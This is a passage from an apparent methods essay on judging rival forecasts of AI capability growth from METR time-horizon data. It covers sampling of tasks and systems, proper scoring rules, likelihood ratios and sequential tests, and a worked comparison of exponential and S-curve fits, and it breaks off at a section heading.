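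Testing two systems on the same tasks partly offsets this loss. Some tasks are hard for both systems, and that shared difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other task by task. Pairing halves the variance of the difference under Miller's formula if both systems' scores vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of 0.5. (His paper gives the reduction as one third, an arithmetic error that carries over into its later examples.) The smaller variance is another reason to measure the starting value and the later result on the same tasks.

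### Why more runs stop helping

Repeating a task shows whether a system got lucky on it, but it can't show how the system would do on a different task. With *K* runs of each task, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / *K*) / *n*

More runs per question shrink only the second term. Miller gives an example comparing two models on 198 questions. With the error in his variance corrected, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 12.9 points to 6.8. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.7.

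Extra runs help even less when a system always passes some tasks and always fails others. Suppose that GPT-5, on 100 tasks near its horizon, always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and succeeds half the time on the rest, which is close to the pattern METR found. The standard error of its success rate would be 5 percentage points with one run per task, 4.2 with six and 4.1 with a million. Nguyen and Fithian found that outcomes repeat in this way throughout METR's data. A system's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's type of curve were right.

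Miller advises evaluators not to remove the randomness from a model's answers by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls it. The model may then give the same wrong answer every time to a question it used to get right in four runs out of ten. In his true-or-false example, the change eliminates the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which more runs cannot reduce.

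### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The standard error covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, and evaluators don't sample tasks at random from the world's work. Naam points out that a test needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over messy ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes having no other agents to work with or compete against and rarely penalising mistakes. Adding a thousand more tasks of the same kind would make the result more precise without making it more representative. These tasks are still a fair test of a forecast of METR's published figure, but not of a forecast of what AI will do in offices.

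### The people behind the human times

The human times also come from a sample, usually about four attempts per task. If individual times for the same task had a standard deviation of one doubling, the average of four successful attempts would have a standard error of half a doubling. Such errors largely cancel over many tasks.

Experts estimated 29% of the human times, and their estimates can share a bias that a larger suite would not remove, because experts who overestimate one long task may overestimate them all. The horizons of the strongest systems depend most on these estimates, since few of the longest tasks have human timings. If the estimates are 50% too high and the timings are right, the best systems' horizons gain an extra 0.6 doublings as those systems move from timed tasks to estimated ones. This equals about four months of progress on A's seven-month trend, and it would favour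 B even though no system had improved any faster.

Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Like other systematic errors in the human times, such a bias matters more for forecasts of a particular horizon than for forecasts of the growth rate, unless it varies with task length.

### Related systems and lucky records

Costa examined 62 AI systems and found METR horizons for 26 of them, all closed systems. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had one. We can therefore use METR's trend to test a forecast about the leading companies' closed models, but we need other data to test a forecast of when open models will catch up.

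The 26 models are not independent either, because developers reuse data, code and training methods from one model to the next and copy what works for their rivals. If one model lands above the trend, its successor probably will too. Suppose the correlation between one model's deviation from the trend and the next model's is 0.5, and halves with each further step. Twelve successive models then give about as much information about the average deviation as four or five independent ones. Someone who treats all twelve as independent will be far too confident that the trend has changed.

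Charts of the frontier usually show only the best system so far, which biases them upward. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and METR measures each with an independent error of half a doubling. The highest result will, on average, be 0.58 doublings too high, or about 1.5 times the true horizon. With two such models, it will be only 0.28 doublings too high. If the number of strong competitors grew from two to five, the record would rise by an average of 0.3 doublings even if the models were no more capable. Errors that shift every system equally, such as those from the choice of tasks, don't add to this bias because they don't affect which system comes first.

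Forecasters who predict the record should include this luck in their predictive distributions. To estimate ability itself, an evaluator can retest the record holder on new tasks, where its luck is unlikely to repeat, or fit the trend to every system near the frontier.

### Release dates and stopping points

The record estimate rises in jumps, while A's and B's trends rise smoothly. According to Lee, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Over two months, A's trend rises by a factor of 1.2 and B's by 1.4. With a deadline the day before Opus 4.6's release, the record would have been half as high as with a deadline the day after.

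Forecasters can reduce this problem in two simple ways. They can give a horizon for any possible release date, so that the evaluator compares each new system with the forecasts for the day it came out. Or they can fix several dates in advance and use the results from all of them, allowing for the possibility that one record still stands on several dates.

Someone who chooses the comparison date after seeing the results can pick one when their preferred forecaster is ahead. Using a cumulative likelihood ratio gives some protection. If one forecaster's probabilities are right and every result counts, the other has at most a 10% chance of ever leading by 10 to 1 on that ratio, however often people check. This limit doesn't apply if someone leaves out the results before a favourable date or quotes the best result alone.

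### Public and internal models

The published record of AI progress also omits many of the models that companies use internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found Anthropic's index growing 1.9 times as fast as before, included unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, whose training runs finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published two weeks later covered only public models.

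The choice of models affects which forecasts the data can rule out. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. According to thezvi, adding the internal models rules this out and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The increase matters little because both figures lie within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The extra models are useful because they came after the jump, when a single jump and a lasting acceleration predict different results. But three models that one company trained within a few months are closely related, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting change than three independent models would be.

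Internal models also raise a problem with dates, because a model may be tested for months between the end of its training and its release. If an analyst dates internal models by the end of training and public ones by release, a three-month gap will make the internal models seem 0.75 doublings further ahead on B's trend than they are. The analyst should use the same kind of date for both.

Outsiders can rarely check such a sample, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies also decide whether to give evaluators this kind of access. The companies that agree may differ from those that refuse, so data from one company usually can't settle a forecast about the whole frontier, including internal models.

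### Judging only the surprises

Forecast questions are a sample too, and people often choose them after the answers are known. For example, after a sudden leap in AI, journalists look for whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if an evaluation covers only the cases that turned out extreme, a forecaster can do well by always predicting extremes, and an honest forecaster looks bad.

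Suppose 20 independent questions each have a 10% chance of a sudden leap. An alarmist gives a 60% chance on every question, a careful forecaster gives 10%, and two leaps happen.

| Questions counted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The 2 with a leap | 36 to 1 for the alarmist |
| The 18 without one | about 2.2 million to 1 for the careful forecaster |
| All 20 | about 60,000 to 1 for the careful forecaster |

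The same thing happens in reverse when a sceptic collects only failed predictions, which makes anyone who always predicts that nothing will happen look accurate.

An evaluator may have good reasons to care most about extreme events. One sound approach is to select questions by something known before the answers, such as their topic or the date they were asked. Another, which Lerch and colleagues discuss, is to score all the cases with a rule that gives more weight to the forecasters' probabilities for extreme outcomes but still penalises false alarms.

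People can also pick forecasters after the results are known. If 30 people guess at random on five questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them gets all five right. That person's record looks impressive only if you don't know about the other 29. As with the best AI system, the remedy is to test that person again, on questions asked after they were singled out.

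### Ten benchmarks, one history

Suppose ten benchmarks all rise faster than A predicted, and each alone favours B by 3 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 59,000 to 1. However, the same few companies train the models behind all ten results, using similar chips and methods, so one good idea or large investment can raise every score together. If the benchmarks' deviations from the forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for task families shows that the ten are equivalent to 1.2 independent tests, and the combined evidence is only about 4 to 1.

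Researchers can rerun a model on the same task, but they cannot rerun 2026 to see how often a breakthrough would have come that year. The ten benchmarks all measure the same course of events, so together they can show very precisely that AI improved quickly but provide little evidence about whether fast improvement was likely beforehand. Even when several companies speed up at once, there may be a single cause, since they hire from one another and buy from the same suppliers.

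Results from a single evaluator can also share its errors. In Costa's audit, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. The squares of the 16 sources' shares of the results add up to 0.54, the same concentration as 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa stresses that repeated measurements from one programme aren't independent replications. If METR's tasks happen to suit recent models, all 52 results may be off in the same direction.

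Results add more information if they come from later periods, when the causes of progress may have changed, from other evaluators with their own tasks, or from fields such as robotics that depend on somewhat different advances. None of these results is fully independent of the others, so each forecaster can give a joint distribution for all of them, including how likely they are to move together. If the forecasters don't, an evaluator should calculate the combined evidence under a low and a high correlation, and call it decisive only if it reaches 10 to 1 under both.

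### A checklist for the samples

1. **Population.** Write down which tasks, systems and questions the conclusion is supposed to cover, and which kinds the sample leaves out.
2. **Tasks.** Count families as well as tasks, and calculate the effective number. For forecasts 10 points apart, look for at least 190.
3. **Runs.** Average the runs of each task before calculating the standard error. Once a few runs per task agree, spend the remaining budget on new families.
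4. **Human times.** Find out what share of the tasks near the result have experts' estimates, and recalculate with those times 50% higher and 50% lower.
5. **Systems.** List every system tested, including those below the record. Treat successive models from one developer as related.
6. **Records.** If the result is the best of several, subtract the expected luck or check that both forecasts allowed for it.
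7. **Dates.** Confirm that the forecasters fixed the dates in advance. See whether moving a deadline by two months would change the winner.
8. **Internal models.** Include them for both the starting value and the result or for neither, and date them in the same way as public ones.
9. **Questions.** Use every question that both forecasters answered within the agreed topic and period, whatever the outcome.
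10. **Dependence.** Ask what single event could have moved all the results together. If there is an obvious one, don't multiply their likelihood ratios.

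## Scoring the forecasts and weighing the difference

A and B have agreed on their terms, and the test and the sample have passed the checks. A's median forecast for the next record time horizon was 4 hours, and B's was 8. METR has now published a figure of 12 hours. B came closer, but how much that should count depends on how sure each forecaster was. A scoring rule accounts for this by comparing the whole forecast with the result.

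### The three usual scores

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gave to yes, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The two usual scores are penalties, so lower is better:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual answer)

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the Brier score dates from 1950 and the log score from 1952.

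Suppose each forecast is a bell curve on the scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The chance of a horizon of at least 8 hours was then 16% under A and 50% under B. The horizon reached 8 hours, so the Brier scores are 0.71 for A and 0.25 for B, and the log scores are 1.84 and 0.69 (lower is better for both). The chance of at least 16 hours was 2% under A and 16% under B. The horizon fell short of 16 hours, so A scores slightly better on both rules for that question, which means the winner depends on the threshold used.

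The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

Here *y* is the measured value, *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to results up to *x*, and 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 for thresholds at or above the result and 0 for those below it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, whose journal version appeared in 2007, give a shortcut for bell curves. If the result lies *z* standard deviations from the forecast's centre, then

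CRPS = σ [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of *z*. The score has the same unit as the forecast, which here is doublings.

The log score for a numerical forecast is the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the result. If both forecasts have the same spread σ, the likelihood ratio in B's favour is exp((*a*² − *b*²) / 2σ²), where *a* and *b* are the distances of A's and B's medians from the result. A result of twelve hours is 1.58 doublings above A's median and 0.58 above B's.

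| Spread of each forecast | A's CRPS | B's CRPS | Likelihood ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 1.07 | 0.37 | 3 to 1 |
| Half a doubling | 1.30 | 0.36 | 77 to 1 |
| Half a doubling, plus measurement noise of one doubling | 1.03 | 0.38 | 2.4 to 1 |

Halving the spread multiplies the likelihood ratio by 26 but widens the gap in CRPS by only a third. A's confidence makes his log score much worse, while the CRPS mostly measures how far off he was.

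In the last row, the noise widens each spread to 1.12 doublings, and nearly all the evidence disappears. This adjustment applies only to forecasts of the true horizon. Forecasts of METR's published figure, which the template specifies, already include the noise, so adding it again would count it twice.

### Why they are proper

A score is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating the probabilities they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes *p* but states *r* expects a penalty of

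*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. For the log score, the extra penalty to expect from misstating a belief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the statement, so an honest forecaster avoids it entirely. The CRPS is proper because it adds up Brier scores.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. One is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely expects to score 0.52 by reporting 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) but 0.6 by reporting 100%.

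Gneiting and Raftery show how much damage this can do in practice. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 1.55 times the spread of the five runs, so the runs understated the uncertainty. The researchers then calculated how much to stretch the spread to get the best result under each of several scores. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. When the score was simply the density the forecast gave to the observed pressure, the best factor was 0.05, which would have concentrated already overconfident forecasts almost entirely on a single value.

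### When proper scores disagree

The Brier and log scores always rank two forecasters the same way on a single yes-or-no question, but may rank them differently over several. For example, two sceptics might forecast 20 questions about sudden jumps in AI, of which one happens. The bolder sceptic gave each jump a 1% chance and the milder one gave each 10%. The bolder sceptic does slightly better on total Brier score, with 0.98 against 1.00. Their total log scores are 4.80 and 4.30, which favours the milder one by 1.6 to 1.

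The disagreement between the scores comes from different assumptions about the people who use the forecasts. A user might take a precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold θ. An elementary score for that user gives a penalty of θ for a false alarm and 1 − θ for a missed event. Every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1, where a forecast of 1% rather than 10% can change the user's decision.

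A Murphy diagram, which plots the elementary score at every threshold, therefore shows whether the choice of score matters. A forecaster who does better at every threshold also does better on every proper score. Nguyen and Fithian drew a Murphy diagram for their curves of AI success against task length. They also used the elementary score at 50% to judge the 50% horizons directly, because the 50% horizon is the only part of a curve that affects the score at that threshold.

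The CRPS can also behave oddly, giving a better score for a result the forecaster thought almost impossible than for one they thought likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks a long pause, with a horizon near 4 hours, and no pause, with a horizon near 16, are equally likely. The forecast has a peak at each value, with a spread of a quarter of a doubling. If the result is 8 hours, the CRPS is 0.43. If it is 16, the CRPS is worse, at 0.53. The forecast's density is about 1,500 times lower at 8 hours than at 16, so the log score ranks the two results correctly. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the CRPS for favouring results near the median in this way, and recommends always including the log score.

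The log score is the natural choice for deciding between A and B because it measures evidence. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so the terms should set a minimum probability, such as 0.1%. If the source rounds its figures, a forecaster can also win by placing a thin spike of density on each round number. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting contest. Scoring the probability of a range, such as 11.5 to 12.5 hours, prevents forecasters from exploiting the rounding.

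The Brier score suits long series of yes-or-no questions in which one badly wrong forecast shouldn't decide the comparison. For numerical forecasts, the CRPS is suitable when they are given as a list of simulated outcomes, or when one side gave a distribution and the other a single number.

### Forecasts with only a median or an interval

If A and B had given only their medians, the evaluator could not calculate a likelihood ratio but could still compare their absolute errors, 1.58 doublings against 0.58. Absolute error is the right measure for medians because a forecaster minimises expected absolute error by stating the median. Squared error is the right measure for means, since stating the mean minimises expected squared error.

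The evaluator can also calculate how confident the two forecasters must have been for the result to be decisive. If their forecasts had the same spread, B's lead reaches 10 to 1 only when that spread is below 0.69 doublings, meaning each was 95% sure of being within a factor of about 2.5 of the measured value. Their past errors may show whether such confidence was reasonable.

For a single stated number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. B's forecast of "8 hours" therefore scores 0.58, whereas the same median with a spread of one doubling scores 0.37. Including the spread would have improved B's score here, but would have worsened it if the result had been exactly 8 hours.

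Many forecasters give an interval. For one that should contain the result with probability 1 − α, running from *l* to *u*, the proper score is

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

With a spread of one doubling, A's 80% interval runs from 1.6 to 9.7 hours and B's from 3.3 to 19.4. Both are 2.6 doublings wide. B's interval contains the result, so his score is just the width, 2.6. A's interval misses the result by 0.3 doublings, and the penalty is ten times the miss, so his score is 2.6 plus 3, or 5.6.

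Counting how often the intervals contain the result is not enough. In a simulation, Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods for producing 95% intervals, and each method's intervals contained the result about 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest intervals on average because it shrank them to a single point whenever uncertainty was greatest. It got a worse interval score than the method based on the true probabilities.

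If a forecaster gives a median and one or more intervals, the weighted interval score combines them. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* sets out the usual weights:

WIS = (½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (α/2) × interval score) / (*K* + ½)

where *m* is the median and *K* the number of intervals. With their medians and 80% intervals alone, A scores 0.90 and B 0.37, close to their full CRPS of 1.07 and 0.37. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* explains that this score approximates the CRPS, and that a similar shortcut for the log score would require someone to fill in the distribution between the stated points. That matters for A, because 12 hours lies outside his interval and any density there would be the evaluator's invention.

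### Hours or doublings

So far all the errors have been in doublings. Measuring them in hours can change the winner. Imagine three measurements at equal intervals, of 1, 4 and 12 hours, and two curves that forecasters had drawn beforehand:

| | First | Second | Third | Squared error, hours | Squared error, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1 | 4 | 12 | | |
| Exponential | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 0.34 |
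| Straight line | 2 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 1.41 |

The straight line has the smaller total error when misses are measured in hours. The exponential's last miss alone contributes 9 of its 10 points, while the straight line's twofold error at the start adds only one point to its total. The exponential has a much smaller error when misses are measured in doublings. The choice of unit also matters for published comparisons, since *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve by minimising squared error in hours.

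Scoring errors in hours also favours low forecasts. If the result is 12 hours, a forecast of 6 is off by 6 hours and a forecast of 24 is off by 12, although each is off by one doubling. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found the same imbalance in forecasts of epidemics, which also grow exponentially. They showed that an error on the log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Doublings are therefore the right unit when forecasters disagree about the pace of growth.

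Bosse and colleagues then rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. The models' average rankings depended on whether the scores used raw counts or logarithms. Scoring raw counts penalised models most for missing a peak, while scoring logarithms penalised them more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. The forecast that combined the models ranked first on both scales.

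Someone planning a budget might reasonably care about hours, but the parties should choose the scale before the result arrives. They should also convert the forecasts and the result to that scale before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterwards makes the score improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues this favored overconfident models.

Differences in log score don't depend on the scale. Switching from doublings to hours multiplies both forecasters' densities at 12 hours by the same factor, which cancels in the likelihood ratio.

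### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of all the results under one forecast or theory, divided by their probability under the other. When both forecasters have stated their probabilities in full, it is the same thing as the likelihood ratio, and

ln(Bayes factor for B) = A's total log score − B's total log score

With a spread of one doubling, the log scores for the 12-hour result are 2.17 and 1.09. The difference, 1.08, is the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is about 3. I. J. Good pointed out this connection in 1952 and called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence.

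Gneiting and Raftery describe a method by Philip Dawid for scoring forecasts of a series of related results. It scores the forecaster on each result by the probability they gave it after seeing the earlier ones. A and B should therefore either be allowed to update their forecasts after every measurement or state a model that updates the forecasts for them.

Bayes factors differ from likelihood ratios when a theory has adjustable parameters. Suppose C's theory fits almost any pace of progress, so before the measurement it spread its probability evenly over the six doublings from 1 hour to 64. Once METR has published 12 hours, C can choose parameters that give exactly 12, but the Bayes factor averages over all the values the parameters might have had. C's density at 12 hours was one sixth per doubling, compared with 0.34 for B and 0.11 for A. C therefore loses to B by 2 to 1 but beats A, who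 made a definite prediction and missed, by 1.5 to 1.

### A series of score differences

Researchers who have many results often ask whether one forecaster's average lead is larger than luck would produce. Economists usually answer with the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It takes the difference between the two scores for each result and divides the average difference by its standard error:

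DM = *d̄* / √(*V*/*n*)

where *d̄* is the average, *n* the number of results and *V* the variance of the differences, with an allowance for correlation between neighbouring ones.

Suppose A and B have forecast six results, each one step ahead, and B's leads in CRPS were 0.7, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.3, the variance is 0.11 and DM is 2.2. In a long series, two equally good forecasters would produce a value this far from zero only 3% of the time. But six results are not a long series. The usual correction for small samples, which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applied even to some 200 observations, multiplies the statistic by

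√((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) / *n*)

where *h* is the number of steps ahead. As *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) explains, the evaluator then compares the corrected value with Student's *t* distribution, which allows more room for luck. In the example DM falls to 2.0, and luck would produce such a value 10% of the time. If A and B had forecast quarterly results a year ahead, *h* would be 4 and the factor 0.41. Hardly any lead could survive that in six results.

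The test has other weaknesses that matter for AI forecasts:

- Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that it loses power as successive differences become more alike. Beyond a certain point it starts finding winners where there are none.
- It looks only at the average. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) notes that it may detect nothing if one forecaster was better early on and the other later, as could happen if AI progress changed pace halfway through.
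- It can reward overconfidence when it compares interval forecasts. Until a result falls outside an interval, the forecaster with narrower intervals gets the better score every time. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that while misses are scarce the test tends to declare this forecaster the winner whatever the truth, and that no valid test could do much better than admit ignorance.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

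People rarely decide in advance how many AI results to wait for. They check after each one and write about the difference when it seems large. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated repeated checking with a standard *t*-test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the evaluator also checked at three earlier points in a series of 600 forecasts and stopped at the first significant difference, the false alarm rate rose to 12%.

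In their alternative, an evaluator starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the claim that A's forecasts are at least as good as B's. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the evaluator can't expect to gain. The money the evaluator has at any point is called an e-value. Like the cumulative likelihood ratio, it can be checked repeatedly, because the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the claim is true.

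A gave a 16% chance that the horizon will reach 8 hours, and B gave 50%. If the true chance were 33%, halfway between them, both would have the same expected Brier score. A is the better forecaster if the true chance is lower than that, and B is better if it is higher. The evaluator who bets at B's probability multiplies the stake by 0.50/0.33, or 1.5, if the answer is yes, and by 0.50/0.67, or 0.75, if it is no.

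The likelihood ratio for the same yes is 3.1 to 1. It is larger because it tests B's claim only against A's exact figure of 16%, while the e-value tests it against every probability at which A would be at least as good as B, up to 33%. The e-value would need eight such answers in a row to pass 20, and the likelihood ratio would need three. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that their method detects real differences less readily than the Diebold–Mariano test, though the two methods mostly led to the same conclusions in their comparison of rain forecasts at four European airports. They also quote a scale on which an e-value between 10 and 32 is strong evidence and only one above 100 is decisive, so A and B's threshold of 10 to 1 is lenient by that standard.

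Their test examines the claim that A was at least as good as B on every occasion, so rejecting it shows only that B was better at some point. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) test the more useful claim about the average difference, and they give an interval for it that stays valid however long the comparison runs. Their method needs a bounded score, so it suits the Brier score better than the log score.

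They tried it on 25,165 baseball games, comparing FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by bookmakers' odds. The bookmakers were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. AI forecasters disagree far more than baseball forecasters do, so fewer results are needed to tell them apart. Even so, a dozen measurements will usually be too few for such a test to decide between them, and an evaluator may have to rely on the likelihood ratio, which requires stronger assumptions.

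### Scores on past data

Forecasters often argue that their curve fits the existing measurements better. A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always does, so statisticians subtract something for each one. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are the most common ways to do this:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the highest likelihood the curve can reach by adjusting its parameters. A lower score is better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the likelihood by a factor of at least 2.7 under AIC, or √*n* under BIC, which is 3.9 for 15 AI systems.

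These penalties correct for flexibility within the range of the data, but they don't show whether the same curve will hold two years later. When an exponential and an S-curve differ by 1% over the whole record, the exponential will score about 2 points better on AIC because it has one fewer parameter, whether or not growth is about to level off.

Cross-validation hides part of the data, fits the curve to the rest and scores it on the hidden part. The kind of data hidden determines what the score is evidence for. Nguyen and Fithian split METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They kept families whole so that no curve was fitted to near-duplicates of the tasks it was scored on. They combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, and their flexible curve won on all 12 resulting measures. This is good evidence that the curve describes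 how today's AI systems handle unseen tasks, but it isn't evidence about next year's systems, because the same systems appear in both the fitted and the hidden data and the fit ignores release dates.

For comparing forecasts, it is better to fit each curve to the data up to some date, score its prediction of the next result, add that result to the data and repeat. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Dawid proved that BIC and this running score agree in the long run, but a dozen or so frontier systems are far too few to rely on that agreement. Even the running score is not fully out-of-sample if somebody chose the type of curve after seeing the whole series. A forecast published before the result arrived avoids this problem, so one later measurement can be stronger evidence than a better fit to many earlier ones.

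### When both forecasts fail

A likelihood ratio shows which of two forecasts did better, even if both were terrible. Suppose A and B each had a spread of half a doubling, and the result was 40 hours instead of 12. The ratio would favour B by about 80,000 to 1, but B had put the chance of a result that high at less than 1 in 500,000, so the sensible conclusion is that both were wrong.

The evaluator should therefore also check each forecast separately, by finding where the result fell in its distribution. With a spread of one doubling, 12 hours is at the 94th percentile of A's forecast and the 72nd of B's, so neither has clearly failed. With a spread of half a doubling, A gave a result of at least 12 hours a probability below 1 in 1,000. If A left out METR's measurement error, adding it raises that probability to 8%.

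Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend collecting these percentiles over many results. If the forecasts are sound, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Percentiles clustered near 100 mean the forecasts are consistently too low, and clusters at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, offer e-values for this check, so evaluators can stop it at any time too.

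A mixture of the two forecasts may do better than either if they err in opposite directions or are right at different times. If the mixture starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule as results arrive, it never falls behind the better forecast by more than 2 to 1 over the whole series. For the 12-hour result, with spreads of one doubling, the mixture trails B by 1.5 to 1 and leads A by 2 to 1.

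Mixing the forecasts doesn't help when both are too high or both too low. At 40 hours, for example, the mixture is nearly as wrong as B. The forecasters then need wider distributions, as in the weather example, or a different account of what drives progress. Either change makes a new forecast, which only later results can test.

A judge can prepare for this by keeping some probability for "neither". Suppose she starts with 45% on A, 45% on B and 10% on neither, and represents "neither" with C's even spread from 1 to 64 hours. If A and B have half-doubling spreads, then after a result of 12 hours she puts about 1% on A, 91% on B and 8% on neither. After a result of 40 hours, she puts more than 99.9% on neither.

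### Where judges can still differ

A judge might reasonably start out thinking A ten times as credible as B, perhaps because A has a longer record or because the growth of many technologies has slowed. After the 12-hour result, she would still favour A by 3.4 to 1 if the spreads were one doubling, but she would favour B by 7.7 to 1 if they were half a doubling. If she added METR's measurement noise to the half-doubling spreads, she would favour A again, by about 4 to 1. Her view of the measurement error matters as much as her opinion of the forecasters, and it is easier to check because METR publishes its intervals.

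If one judge starts at 10 to 1 for A and another at 10 to 1 for B, the evidence must favour B by at least 100 to 1 before both judges favour B by at least 10 to 1. That takes five results as strong as the 3 to 1 in the example, or more if the results are related. Until then, neither judge is being unreasonable, provided that both fixed their starting odds before seeing the results and use the same likelihood ratio. An evaluator writing for both should publish that ratio for each plausible level of noise, along with the starting odds at which the verdict would change.

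## Worked comparison: continued doubling or levelling off

METR's exponential trend implies that time horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School argued that the same data support levelling off about equally well. Both groups published curves with dates, so later measurements can test them.

### The rival curves

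METR's exponential has two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. Ge and colleagues fitted two alternative curves to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR counted as state of the art, the last from November 2025.

The first is a single sigmoid, or S-curve, with three parameters:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁*d* + δ₂))

Here *d* is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection is the date when the horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month, and the curve is then at half its ceiling. The fitted inflection is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

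The second is a two-part model. It treats a system's ability as the product of its base model and its "reasoning", the training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The curve has six parameters and two parts, base and reasoning, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The base part passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning part was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

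Ge and colleagues support the second model with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more and more slowly, and flattens after the last. Progress from a series of technologies that each level off can therefore look exponential for years. But in the theorem the growth rate only falls, whereas METR's estimates show faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period. The fitted model can reproduce that speed-up only because reasoning starts partway through.

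The fits give little reason to prefer one curve. The mean squared error is 27 for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, so the typical errors are about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. Because the errors are measured in minutes, the early systems barely affect the fit. A curve that put GPT-4's horizon at zero instead of 5.4 minutes would add 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 10% would add 190. The sigmoid therefore mostly describes the last few systems.

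Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids and got an error of 2,875. METR's exponential is a special case of that model, with γ₂ set to zero. A flexible curve can't fit worse than its special case if both minimise the same error, so we can't rank the curves by these errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they and METR fitted the curves by different criteria.

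They also acknowledge that all the errors are in-sample, that their models have more parameters, and that a continuing exponential is plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they asked that later data decide which models had forecast better. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, in which they assert that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. It repeats the claim that the inflection has passed.

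### Four shapes that fit the same past

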